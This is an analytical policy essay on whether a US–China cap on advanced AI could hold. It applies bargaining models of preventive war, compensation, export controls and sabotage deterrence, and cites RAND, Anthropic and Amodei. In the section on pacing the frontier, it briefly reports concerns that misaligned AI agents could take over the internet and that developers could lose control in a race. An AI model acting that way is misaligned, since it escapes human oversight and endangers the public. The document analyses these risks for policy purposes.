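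This danger is smaller if the concessions are small. As Powell recounts, Fearon later proved that bargaining over sources of power doesn't have to end in war when each concession shifts power only slightly. One side keeps asking for a little more, and the other always does better by agreeing than by fighting. War requires a concession that shifts the balance of power abruptly. In Powell's version, where war destroys a fixed fraction *d* of the benefits, fighting is certain only if the shift is at least *d*/(1 − *d*), or 25 percentage points if war would destroy a fifth of the benefits. So regular small shipments of chips would be less dangerous than handing over a complete frontier model. Sceptics could fairly reply that a leader which keeps making small concessions would avoid war but still lose the cap.

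### If the shift can't be reversed

Advanced AI might produce a larger shift in power than any on record. The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough power for one state to impose its preferred outcome on all others and keep that position. If the riser in the example went from 0.3 to 1 instead of 0.6, the leader would attack at any cost below 0.6, even after the greatest possible concession.

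A leader that races ahead to escape the problem of a rising China could also give China a motive for preventive war. If the leader were about to reach a decisive strategic advantage, China would be the declining state, with 0.3 today and nothing from the next period onwards. By the same calculation, China would attack if the cost of war were below 0.2.

States keep many agreements without an enforcer because they expect to deal with each other again and don't want to lose the benefits of future cooperation. A decisive strategic advantage would remove that restraint. Its holder could break any earlier promise, and nobody could retaliate. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Expecting to meet often doesn't make them safe, because whoever is betrayed first dies and can't retaliate. If a secret breakout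 could lead to permanent dominance, the parties to an AI cap would be in much the same position.

Rivals would fear how a state might use superintelligence more than the fact that it had built it. China might accept an American superintelligence if it could be certain of keeping its independence and sharing in the wealth, since that would be far better than risking a nuclear war. But no American government can guarantee what a later one would do with that much power. This argument depends on whether a lead in AI could become decisive. If the lead would be modest or temporary, a cheated state could still retaliate, and the ordinary reasons for keeping agreements would apply.

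### What the evidence supports

Researchers have tested parts of this argument in the laboratory and with historical data. In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) ran an experiment based on Fearon's model, with real money at stake. One player proposed a division of a resource, and the other could accept or reject it. Rejection led to a costly lottery for the whole resource. The players' odds in the lottery changed over time. Tingley varied the probability that their interaction would continue, and both players knew that probability.

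In many experiments, people cooperate more when they expect to meet again. Fearon's model predicts the opposite when power is shifting, because a longer future gives the declining player more to lose from the new balance. In the numerical example, if the discount factor were 0.5 instead of 0.9, the declining player would gain nothing by attacking, whatever losses the attack caused, so long as the rising player conceded everything in the first period. Tingley's results supported the prediction. Costly breakdowns were more common when the players were more likely to keep interacting, especially once they had experience of the game. The effect of experience suggests that people were learning the incentives rather than making beginners' mistakes.

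Governments may be less patient than this logic requires. Ripsman and Levy, whom Tingley quotes, note that democratic leaders tend to have short time horizons, which weakens their incentive to act now against a future threat. Impatience also makes an early freeze less appealing. With a discount factor of 0.5, the freeze in the example is worth 0.15 to the leading state rather than 0.27. An American president thinking mainly about the next election might neither attack China's data centres nor give up much to cap them.

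Historical tests are harder because the theory is about what leaders expected, while most data record the power that states had at the time. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, Bell and Johnson (2015) built a statistical model of expected future power to address this. They found that the better a state's expected chance of winning a future war, the more likely its adversary is to attack it now. This is closer to Fearon's argument than a comparison of strong and weak states, but a statistical forecast is only a proxy for what a particular government believed. A forecast based on past changes in national power would also be less reliable when technology changes suddenly.

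The First World War, which Copeland traces to German fear of a growing Russia, shows how the mechanism can contribute to a war without being its only cause. Fearon points out that a stronger Russia could have harmed Germany or Austria-Hungary without attacking them, by pursuing a more aggressive policy in the Balkans, which Austrian leaders thought would endanger their empire. Russia would have had good reason to promise restraint in exchange for peace, but nobody could have enforced such a promise, so it was hardly worth proposing. Yet German leaders seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would back down. Fearon concludes that the preventive motive made Germany more willing to risk war but probably did not cause the war by itself.

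All this evidence concerns declining states that attack, or players who reject an offer. It supports the sceptics' account of why promises fail when power is shifting, but it doesn't directly test whether a limit on power itself would hold. Tingley's players could not have agreed to such a limit, because the experiment fixed the change in their odds in advance. States sometimes have more choice, and Fearon himself noted that a rising state may want to limit the sources of its new strength, or transfer some of them to its rival, to avoid an attack. He saw an example in the European custom of "compensation", by which a state that gained territory was supposed to let its rivals make gains as well. A government can't easily give away economic growth, but it decides how many data centres to build. An agreement not to build them could stop the shift that makes the rising state's other promises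 worthless, although that state might later want to break this promise too.

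## The case that a cap can bind by stopping the shift in power

A shift in power is "endogenous" when it results from a state's decision to build, as much of the growth in AI does, and states can bargain over such a shift directly. A rising state that promised not to build could still break its promise, but it would have to do so while it was weak. Because building takes time, the leading state may be able to respond before the rising state benefits.

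### Bargaining over the sources of power

Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, studied states that bargain over things, such as territory, that affect who would win a later war. He found that small concessions need not end in war. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that war can still happen if states like taking risks, if they can't divide the object, or if a change in who holds it makes power jump.

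Chips therefore suit this kind of bargaining better than trained models, which a state can't hand over in small steps. Power might also jump if AI systems could take over AI research, and the last small increase in compute could then matter more than all the earlier ones, so negotiators would find it easier to bargain over a cap set well below that point than over one set just short of it. Powell (2006) treats the fate of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis as a case of the same commitment problem that causes preventive war. Demanding that China surrender most of its chips at once would require a similarly abrupt concession.

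In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks why a rising state that alarms its rival doesn't give up some of its future power, as states sometimes do when they accept a demilitarised zone or abandon an arms programme. He makes the most general claim, that in a model where both sides know everything relevant, shifts in power never lead to war as long as the two can negotiate over what makes them powerful. If war breaks out, such a negotiation must have been impossible or had too many drawbacks. Chadefaux suggests that third parties and domestic politics can cause this, and both could affect an AI cap. A China that limited its chips to reassure the United States would also be weaker against India and Japan, and an American president would have to impose the same limits on some of the country's most valuable companies.

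### Building in plain sight

In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro model a state choosing whether to pay for a military programme that would shift power in its favour. Its rival receives some evidence about the choice and decides whether to attack. Preventive war happens only if the rival is unsure what the state is doing. When the rival can be sure, the state doesn't build if it knows that building would make an attack worthwhile. If an attack wouldn't be worthwhile, the rival lets the state build and gives it better terms. Debs and Monteiro also point out that economic growth alone very rarely shifts power far and fast enough to cause preventive war.

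In the example used for Fearon's argument, building would raise the riser's power from 0.3 to 0.6. The leader's position is worth 0.7 if the riser doesn't build and 0.43 if it does. Suppose the leader would lose 0.1 by attacking, leaving it with 0.6 whether or not the riser was building. If the leader can't tell whether the riser is building in secret, it does better to attack once it thinks the chance is above 37 percent, so it could attack a riser that probably wasn't building. If it would lose only 0.05 by attacking, a 19 percent chance would be enough. Debs and Monteiro conclude that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against targets that are not arming. Their main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

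Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply deterrence of this kind to AI. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", states would sabotage any rival that made an aggressive bid for sole dominance, and the expectation of sabotage would discourage the attempt. If that worked, it would act as a cap without a formal agreement. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from a RAND researcher, replies that the threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could carry it out without using nuclear weapons. If so, the rising state needs some other reason not to build.

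### Paying a state not to build

William Spaniel's *Bargaining over the Bomb* (2019) examines the most obvious alternative, which is to offer concessions. A state that could build nuclear weapons may agree not to if its rival gives it most of what the weapons would have won. Both can gain, because the state saves the cost of the programme. In the example, the riser's position is worth 0.57 if it builds. If the programme's cost is 0.05, the riser should accept anything above 0.52 for not building, and the leader could keep up to 0.48 instead of 0.43.

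In Spaniel's account, the leading state has a reason to keep making concessions as long as the rising state could still build weapons. The agreement therefore depends on the possibility of the weapons programme it is meant to prevent.

The comparison with AI is weaker on the money that a cap would save. Warheads earn no income, whereas the owner of a data centre sells services and may recover the cost of building it. Giving up data centres could therefore leave the rising state financially worse off, apart from any effect on its power. So a bargain over AI probably depends on the danger that racing poses to both sides.

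### Adding a shared danger

Suppose an attack would reduce the leader's payoff by 0.5, to 0.2. That is less than the 0.43 it gets by letting the riser grow, so the riser can ignore the threat. Suppose also that racing carries a 20 percent chance that both sides lose everything. Without a cap, the riser's expected value then falls from 0.57 to 0.456 and the leader's from 0.43 to 0.344, for a total of 0.8. A cap that removed the danger would raise the total to 1. Both states should accept such a cap if it gives the riser between 0.456 and 0.656, because each would get at least as much as it expects without one.

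| Chance of losing everything | Riser's value from waiting | Leader's value from waiting | Riser's share under a cap both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.57 only |
| 10% | 0.513 | 0.387 | 0.513 to 0.613 |
| 20% | 0.456 | 0.344 | 0.456 to 0.656 |
| 50% | 0.285 | 0.215 | 0.285 to 0.785 |

A freeze at today's positions gives the riser 0.3, which is too little for it to accept if the danger is 20 percent. It would accept a freeze without compensation only if the danger were at least about 47 percent. Few governments would keep racing if they believed the danger was that high, so in practice the leader would almost certainly have to compensate the riser. A very high danger also makes force attractive again. Above about 53 percent, the leader would do better to attack even if attacking reduced its payoff by 0.5, provided the attack ended the race.

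The two governments don't have to agree on the danger. If China saw no danger, it would want 0.57, and an American government that put the danger at 20 percent would still be willing to give it that much. But whichever side is more afraid ends up with worse terms, so both have reason to hide their fear by publicly dismissing the risk.

The example also leaves out what both countries would lose by giving up more advanced AI. Suppose a race that avoided disaster would make the total a quarter larger. With a 20 percent chance of disaster, racing would then be worth 0.8 × 1.25, or 1, and a cap would gain them nothing. Someone who expects AI to multiply the world's wealth will therefore want strong evidence of danger before supporting a permanent cap, though a temporary one would give up less.

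The danger also varies over the course of the race. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modelled when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. A laggard that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. One that is both close behind and very hostile is more likely to cut corners on safety. A cap might therefore reduce the danger more in a close, hostile race than in a lopsided one.

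### Two games from RAND

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) studied two countries that share a danger and make no payments. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can substitute for human thought in most economic and military tasks. The countries choose simultaneously between a baseline pace and an accelerated one with less attention to risk. One of them is certain to get AGI first and receives *A*, while the other receives a smaller *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*.

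A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. In an invented example, *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 25 percent, so the gain is 20. If *c* is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma: each accelerates whatever the other does, and both end up with 50 instead of the 60 they would have had at the baseline pace. If *c* is 30, a country that accelerates alone gets 50 instead of 60, so mutual restraint can last. But mutual acceleration can last too, because once one country accelerates, both lose *c* anyway, and the other gets 10 by holding back and 30 by joining in. So even when the danger is large enough to make restraint sensible, each government must also believe that the other is holding back.

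Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, so each can threaten to accelerate for good if the other does. The threat weakens as AGI gets closer, because fewer rounds remain in which to carry it out. Restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and when steady development brings large benefits in the meantime. Abraham and colleagues assume that the chance of AGI is the same in every round. If it rises instead, two countries that were content to hold back for years might start racing near the end.

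In the model, the two countries have the same prospects and see the same risks, so neither is a leader or a riser. Changing the invented example shows why that matters. Suppose the leader has a 70 percent chance of being first at the baseline pace and 85 percent if it accelerates alone, while the riser can raise its chance from 30 to 60 percent by doing the same. Accelerating is then worth 12 to the leader and 24 to the riser. If each expects to lose 18 from the shared danger, the leader would hold back but the riser would not. The riser would hold back only if the danger were greater or if it received some payment.

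Root (2026) is more pessimistic in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also written for RAND. In his simplest game, the United States and China would get the most economic growth by cooperating, but they sabotage each other instead. He then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and AGI-based "wonder weapons", and finds that each makes the rivalry worse. His result for repeated play differs from that of Abraham and colleagues, so governments can't count on the expectation of future dealings to keep a cap in force. It fits Tingley's experiment, in which bargaining broke down more often when players expected to meet again. Root finds room for cooperation only when he adds risks, such as misuse and loss of control, that accumulate as development continues. If the danger grows this way, governments may become willing to sign only late in the race, when a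 cap is harder to enforce.

### Why the leader might stop paying

Compensating the riser creates a second commitment problem, this time on the leader's side. Suppose the two states agree on a cap that gives the riser a share of 0.5, although its power alone would secure only 0.3. Once the riser has stopped building, the leader could withhold the extra 0.2.

While the riser can resume at any time, the leader does better to keep giving it the agreed share of the benefits. If the leader stopped, it would have 70 percent of the benefits for one period and then face a race, for a total of about 0.38, compared with 0.5 under the cap. The riser can't ask for more than about 0.62, because the leader would then gain by cheating, even though it would in principle accept anything up to 0.656.

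If the riser could never resume, the leader would get 0.7 by ending its payments, so it would end them. The riser would foresee this and might refuse to sign. Suppose both governments know that the riser will lose the ability to resume after ten periods. In the tenth, complying would get the riser at most everything for one period and 30 percent afterwards, which is worth 0.37. Racing is worth 0.456, so the riser leaves. In the ninth period, the leader knows that the riser will race in the tenth even if the payments continue, so it stops paying. The riser therefore leaves in the ninth period instead, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period back to the first. Real governments wouldn't know the date, which makes the collapse less certain. But a riser whose researchers were emigrating, or whose chips were wearing out, would have good reason to leave while it still could.

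Spaniel uses similar reasoning to help explain the Soviet bomb. After the Second World War, the United States was too exhausted to threaten a preventive war credibly, but it might have recovered. The Soviet Union could expect any American concessions to end once the threat became credible, so it had reason to build its weapons before then.

The riser's ability to resume would also let it break out, which the leader fears. Scher and colleagues, who treat this as a safety problem in their draft treaty, acknowledge the concern that a state allowed to keep its chips could break out quickly. They estimate that a breakout might take a decade or more if states instead dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them. Dismantling would give other countries much more time to intervene, but it would also remove most of the riser's leverage. If resuming changed the balance of power only after ten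 periods, the riser's threat to race would be worth about 0.32 instead of 0.456. The leader could then cut the riser's compensation almost to nothing without provoking a race, so a riser might reasonably refuse to dismantle its chips even if it never intended to use them.

Ideally, a breakout would be slow enough for the leader to respond but fast enough for the riser to use as a threat. Such a speed may not exist. If the leader needs two years to respond, and the riser's threat is worthless when a breakout would take more than one year, no limit on chips will satisfy both.

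### A leader that holds back growth

Besides withholding compensation, a leader can take part of what a weaker state produces. In Monteiro and Debs's model, a dominant state can do this through tariffs, sanctions or control over resources. It can't credibly promise not to, so the weaker state invests less than it would if it could keep all the proceeds.

Suppose, for example, that an investment of *I* produces 20√*I*. A state that expected to keep everything would invest 100 and produce 200, for a net gain of 100. If it expected to keep only 60 percent, it would invest 36 and produce 120, for a combined net gain to the two states of 84. At 30 percent, it would invest 9 and produce 60, for a combined net gain of 51. The weaker the state, the more growth is lost under peace, and if that loss exceeds the losses from war, the two will fight. A weak state may even start a war while it is rising,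 although the models of Fearon and Powell imply that it should wait. Monteiro and Debs use this argument to explain why Germany and Japan went to war with stronger powers in the Second World War.

A nuclear war would harm China far more than any lost growth, so China would be more likely to abandon an AI cap than to fight over one. But a rising state that accepts a cap in return for chips becomes dependent on the state that licenses them. Monteiro and Debs argue that international institutions such as the World Trade Organization reduce this danger by leaving a powerful state worse off if it singles out a weaker one. A cap might offer similar protection by giving a joint body control over the supply of permitted chips. The draft agreement from Scher and colleagues would be run by an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China. This would give China a say in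 the rules but could not stop Washington from imposing sanctions for other reasons.

### Sharing discoveries instead of money

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) suggest a form of compensation that preserves the rising state's ability to resume. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology while checking that they don't build weapons. Their preliminary paper models two states that accumulate AI knowledge through research and race towards "transformative AI", a breakthrough that greatly benefits the first state to reach it and harms the other. Research sometimes causes accidents that hurt both.

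Under the proposed bargain, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing, or the laggard starts its own research, both return to racing permanently. The laggard gets tested technology without paying to develop it, and there are fewer accidents because only one state is experimenting.

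Stafford and Trager compare this with paying the laggard in cash. Under a cash deal, the leader pulls further ahead each year and has less to fear from a race, so it is willing to pay less and less. If the laggard would eventually be too far behind to compete, it will leave the deal before then, and the leader will anticipate this. Cash tends to fail where sharing works if minor discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is a long way off. In other cases, only cash works. Letting the laggard use the leader's models without learning how they work would have much the same weakness as cash, because the laggard would keep falling behind and the leader could cut off access.

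Sharing depends on the size of the gap. For one set of values, both states cooperate when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If it is only one ahead, the laggard thinks it can win and races. If it is three or more ahead, the leader isn't worried enough to share. High stakes can encourage sharing because they make a leader with a modest lead more afraid of losing. When Stafford and Trager reduced the harm of losing from four times the winner's benefit to the same size as that benefit, the leader refused to share at any gap.

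They also found that the bargain can sometimes survive without inspection, even if the laggard can do secret research, for instance when transformative AI is distant or accidents are very costly. The laggard then gains little by cheating, because it receives the leader's older discoveries anyway.

A bigger problem for the rising state is how the bargain ends. The leader keeps the final discovery to itself and gets transformative AI first, and the rising state can no longer punish it. China would be giving up its chance to compete in exchange for older technology and a promise about how the United States would behave after winning. This could suit a state that expected to lose the race anyway, but one that expected to overtake would want the leader to stop as well.

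### What growth remains uncapped

Stafford and Trager's bargain doesn't limit the leader's own progress. In the game from Abraham and colleagues, restraint only means a safer pace, and one country is still certain to reach AGI first. The draft agreement from Scher and colleagues comes much closer to stopping the shift in power, because it would bind both countries and cover research as well as training.

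Besides the steady improvement of algorithms, Scher and colleagues worry about sudden advances. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. After another advance of that size, a training run of about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP could match one that previously needed 10²⁴ FLOP. A different approach to AI might need far less computation still. The draft would therefore have governments monitor AI research through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the banned research. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods.

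The agreement would have no fixed end date. It would last, potentially for decades, until conditions were safe enough, which might mean after years of successful research on controlling AI. Leaving the end date open also has a strategic advantage, because neither side could plan around a known final period.

Even so, the draft leaves several ways for power to shift. Countries could keep using current models and developing narrow AI, such as self-driving cars. They could also make more chips, as long as inspectors tracked them. A country with more electricity and factories might therefore use the same models far more in its economy and armed forces. If the rising state were better at this, the leading state would keep declining under the cap, though more slowly, and the old motive for preventive attack would gradually return. If the leading state were better at it, the rising state would fall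 further behind and its threat to resume would lose value.

Leaving some growth uncapped could also help by replacing compensation. In the shared-danger example, suppose a cap removes the danger but lets the riser's power increase from 0.3 to 0.5 in the next period and no further. The riser then gets 0.48, compared with the 0.456 it could expect from racing, and the leader gets 0.52, compared with 0.344. The riser's own strength secures its share, so it doesn't depend on payments that the leader could later withhold. Once at parity, the riser would also have no reason to resume racing, since a race would be worth 0.472 to it and keeping to the cap would be worth 0.5. At the outset, both sides would accept any limit on the riser's power between about 0.47 and 0.70.

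A cap that lets the riser catch up is therefore easier to keep than a freeze with compensation, but it gives up the gap in power that Organski thought kept the peace. It would also require the leader to stop advancing while its rival caught up, and to trust that the cap would keep the riser from going past parity. A leader unwilling to do this must make its promise of compensation believable or try to secure its lead without an agreement.

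## The case for securing the lead without an agreement

Denying China advanced chips requires no promise from Beijing. If the chips don't arrive, Chinese companies train weaker models, and the United States doesn't have to stop building its own or compensate China for stopping. Most supporters of this approach would still talk to China about AI safety, but they would rather wait until China has little hope of catching up.

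*2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, sets out two scenarios. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028 and the gap is growing, so China does not match that year's American models until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Chinese models trail by only a few months, and China makes up the difference by adopting them faster in its economy and armed forces. Anthropic thinks the US government may be able to lock in the longer lead if it acts soon.

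The argument rests on compute, where Anthropic expects a lead to compound because a company with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms sooner. Anthropic cites a comparison of company plans in which Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It says Chinese developers stay close partly by smuggling American chips or renting them in foreign data centres, and partly by distillation, which here means training a model on the outputs of a stronger American one without permission. Anthropic therefore wants the US government to close the gaps in its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, punish distillation, and promote American AI abroad so that other countries don't come to depend on Chinese systems.

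### Negotiating from strength

Anthropic also thinks a lead would make AI safer. A close race pushes companies to release models before testing them properly and makes governments afraid to regulate. Anthropic says it supports talks with China and thinks they would go best if the United States were far ahead and had more leverage over Beijing. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin likewise expects tighter export controls to strengthen the American position if Washington ever wants a treaty.

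The bargaining model gives some support to this. In the earlier example with a 20 percent chance of shared disaster, the riser could expect 0.456 from waiting, so it would refuse a freeze worth 0.3. If denial holds the riser's eventual power to 0.4 instead of 0.6, waiting is worth only about 0.31, and the riser would accept a freeze with very little compensation. The leader would then have almost no compensation to withhold later, which nearly removes its own commitment problem. But this works only if the riser believes denial will last. If it expects to make its own chips within a few years, it will demand as much compensation as before.

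The short history of AI talks doesn't show that a large lead helps them succeed. When the United States and China first held talks, in May 2024, the United States had a comfortable lead, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. Those talks produced no limits. The standing dialogue and the channel for reporting incidents came in 2026, after China had narrowed the gap. Alarm over that summer's AI incidents may explain the change better than the balance of power.

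Anthropic has money at stake. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that the company is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The controls it asks for would hold back companies that offer rival models at much lower prices. But Anthropic has also turned away some customers. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee on its behalf that since September 2025 it has refused to serve companies anywhere whose majority owners are based in China. Anthropic's argument may still be right, but its commercial motive is a reason to look for other evidence, especially on its claim that denial won't produce a strong Chinese chip industry.

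### Slowing down while staying ahead

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the United States to slow down as well in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had begun to accelerate its own development, and worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet. He thought that even an extra year or two of safety research before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. Under his proposal, companies would keep training models, but outside evaluators would work inside each company. Companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible".

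Amodei would slow China without its consent so that America could slow down and still keep its lead. He asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to data centres (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). If the government did this well, he wrote, it would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years" (quoted in Global Times, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*). In a second essay, on 30 November, he made the link to safety clearer, arguing that tighter controls would give American companies room to develop their models more carefully (InfoCom, 2026, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*). He also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a more capable model to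 improve future ones. Trump instead cites the risk that China might catch up as a reason for lighter rules.

How much caution the American lead allows depends on how far China relies on American progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American developers closely. Following includes distillation, buying training data that has become cheaper, and copying methods that others have already proved. If American companies held back each new model for six months, Chinese developers would have six months less material to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on compute or on automated research would use up part of the lead, though probably not all of it. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, also considers the lead large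 enough to allow pacing, because he puts the American advantage in compute at about nine to one.

However, Amodei's two policies interfere with each other. If controls stop Chinese companies from learning from American models, those companies will no longer slow down when the Americans do. By ChinaTalk's figures, ending all such learning would widen the gap to 13 or 14 months. A six-month American pause would then shorten the gap by the full six months, to roughly what it is now, so the controls could make up for the pause but wouldn't also widen the lead.

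### Does denial slow China?

Executives at leading Chinese AI companies blame export controls for their shortage of compute, and Anthropic treats this as confirmation that the controls work. The executives have a reason to complain, since they want to buy the chips, but they are also contradicting their own government, whose officials present the controls as futile.

Yet NDTV reports that China has kept narrowing the gap despite the restrictions. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Anthropic was warning that Chinese rivals were closing the gap rapidly through distillation. If evasion explains the narrowing, better enforcement could reverse it. That would mean monitoring data centres in several countries, including Japan, which Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told NDTV would be "a matter of degrees and effort".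 In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to cover remote access, but the Senate had not passed it by May. The Commerce Department's November restrictions on remote access cover only certain chips.

The usual objection to denying China chips is that it gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Anthropic replies that Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before the controls began, and still can't make enough good ones. Later events give this reply some support. The Trump administration has been willing to sell China Nvidia's H200 chips, which are less advanced than the company's best, and Beijing has avoided them to develop its own industry. So selling more chips would not necessarily keep China dependent. But Beijing may be cautious because earlier controls showed that Washington was prepared to cut off supplies. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society said in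 WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) that each country wants to make sure the other "cannot establish a tech chokepoint over them".

In the running example without the shared danger, delaying the riser's growth by three periods was worth about 0.07 to the leader. If denying the riser chips causes that delay but also leads it to build a chip industry that eventually raises its power to 0.65 instead of 0.6, the gain shrinks to 0.04. If the riser's power ends up above about 0.71, the leader would have done better to sell it the chips.

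The value of a lead depends largely on when AI matters most. Amodei describes the next three to five years as the period of greatest geopolitical importance. If he is right, a Chinese chip industry that matures in the late 2030s will arrive too late to make much difference. But if AI changes national power over several decades, as electricity did, a lead of a year or two is a small gain from a policy that gives China a lasting reason to become self-sufficient.

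China can also withhold supplies from the United States. It dominates the supply of rare earths, which are used in missiles and drones, and American data centres use many Chinese components. According to NDTV, Xi's threats over rare earths made Trump retreat from three-digit tariffs and stopped a rule that would have extended American sanctions to many more Chinese companies. Washington therefore can't tighten its controls as far as it likes without risking Chinese retaliation.

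### How denial looks from China

Chinese analysts immediately noticed that Amodei was asking for both cooperation and containment. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, told Global Times that Amodei was "explicitly seeking to widen the US technological lead over China" while admitting that a global slowdown would need China's help. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Amodei was protecting his company from Chinese open-source models. Global Times is a state newspaper and chooses whom it quotes, but Lee, who works for an American institute, raised a similar difficulty. If Washington wants China to cooperate on safety while denying it compute, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

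Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University told NDTV that if the United States wants cooperation on AI, China would like it to remove export controls and take Chinese companies off its blacklists. Before any dialogue on sensitive technical matters, he said, "there must first be mutual political trust". These conditions conflict with the plan of American supporters of denial, who want to build up US strength before negotiating, not give some of it up. Beijing has been more flexible in practice, since it agreed to the September dialogue with the controls still in place, but talking commits it to much less than accepting a cap would.

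Resentment has spread beyond officials. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote on his blog in September that everyone should have the most advanced AI, openly and cheaply. "I especially don't want Anthropic controlling the most advanced artificial intelligence or AGI," he added, in the translation in ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. He compared the prospect to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. Most online comments on the post were supportive, though they are not a survey. Liu was objecting to Anthropic's power more than to export controls, but Chinese researchers would have to take part in safety work with Americans, and in Organski's terms they are becoming less satisfied.

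Some Chinese thinkers want China to compete in ways that chip controls don't prevent. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di recommends subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get "as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI". Anthropic's plan to promote American AI abroad targets the same countries. The leading state could therefore keep its advantage in frontier models and still lose influence to a rival with cheaper ones.

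### The beliefs that justify racing

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman start from two beliefs that might lead the United States to race for superintelligence. These are that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally. If both are true, they argue, a rival that expects to lose the race has strong reason to attack before it loses. They add that a race makes developers more likely to lose control of the technology, and that the winning government would hold enough power to endanger its own country's democracy.

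In the earlier example, the riser had a motive to attack a leader that was about to take everything. The leader's motive to race is just as strong. Suppose power would stay at 0.7 to 0.3 without a race, and racing would give the leader a 50 percent chance of total dominance from the next period onwards. The leader then expects to gain 0.135 from racing, and the riser expects to lose the same amount. The leader should race if racing would cost it less than 0.135, and the riser should attack if an attack would end the race and cost it less than 0.135. New evidence that AI will be decisive strengthens both motives equally.

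Fear of a nuclear war might still hold China back, and Anthropic assumes something like this when it predicts that an overwhelming American lead would deter aggression. It also expects "an ongoing contest for advantage" rather than a race with a finish line. If no lead can be decisive, China has less reason to fear falling behind, but the United States also gains less by staying ahead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. China seems less likely to wait while the United States gains that advantage the more the advantage could accomplish.

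Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Each prefers restraint as long as it believes the other is holding back, so they can cooperate if each can reassure the other. The game from Abraham and colleagues is a trust dilemma only when the shared danger is large enough.

### Deterrence by sabotage

The deterrence Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on the same motive to attack. A rival would have reason to stop a project aimed at dominance whether it expected the project to succeed or its developers to lose control. The rival could start with spying and covert tampering, move on to cyberattacks on data centres and power stations, and bomb them as a last resort. The three argue that sabotage is already easy enough for this deterrent to exist, and they oppose an American "Manhattan Project"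 for superintelligence because China would notice it and respond. Alexandr Wang had taken a less restrained position earlier in 2025, when he bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War," according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

Under this arrangement, neither government has to believe the other's promises, because each holds back when it expects its own project to fail. Suppose, as in the example, that a bid for dominance would lower the leader's payoff by 0.05 and would have a 50 percent chance of succeeding without sabotage. The leader should abandon the bid once it thinks sabotage has more than a 63 percent chance of working. If the bid would be sure to succeed without sabotage, the threshold rises to 81 percent, so sabotage has to be more reliable when the leader expects to gain more from the bid.

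Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND criticised the idea in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, also published in 2025. They think the comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading, because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, while a state that sabotages an AI project has to strike first, based on its judgement of what its rival is building. It may not know how close the rival is, or may doubt that an attack would stop the project. A state that fears being too late also has reason to strike early, and the victim might treat an attack on its territory as the start of a war.

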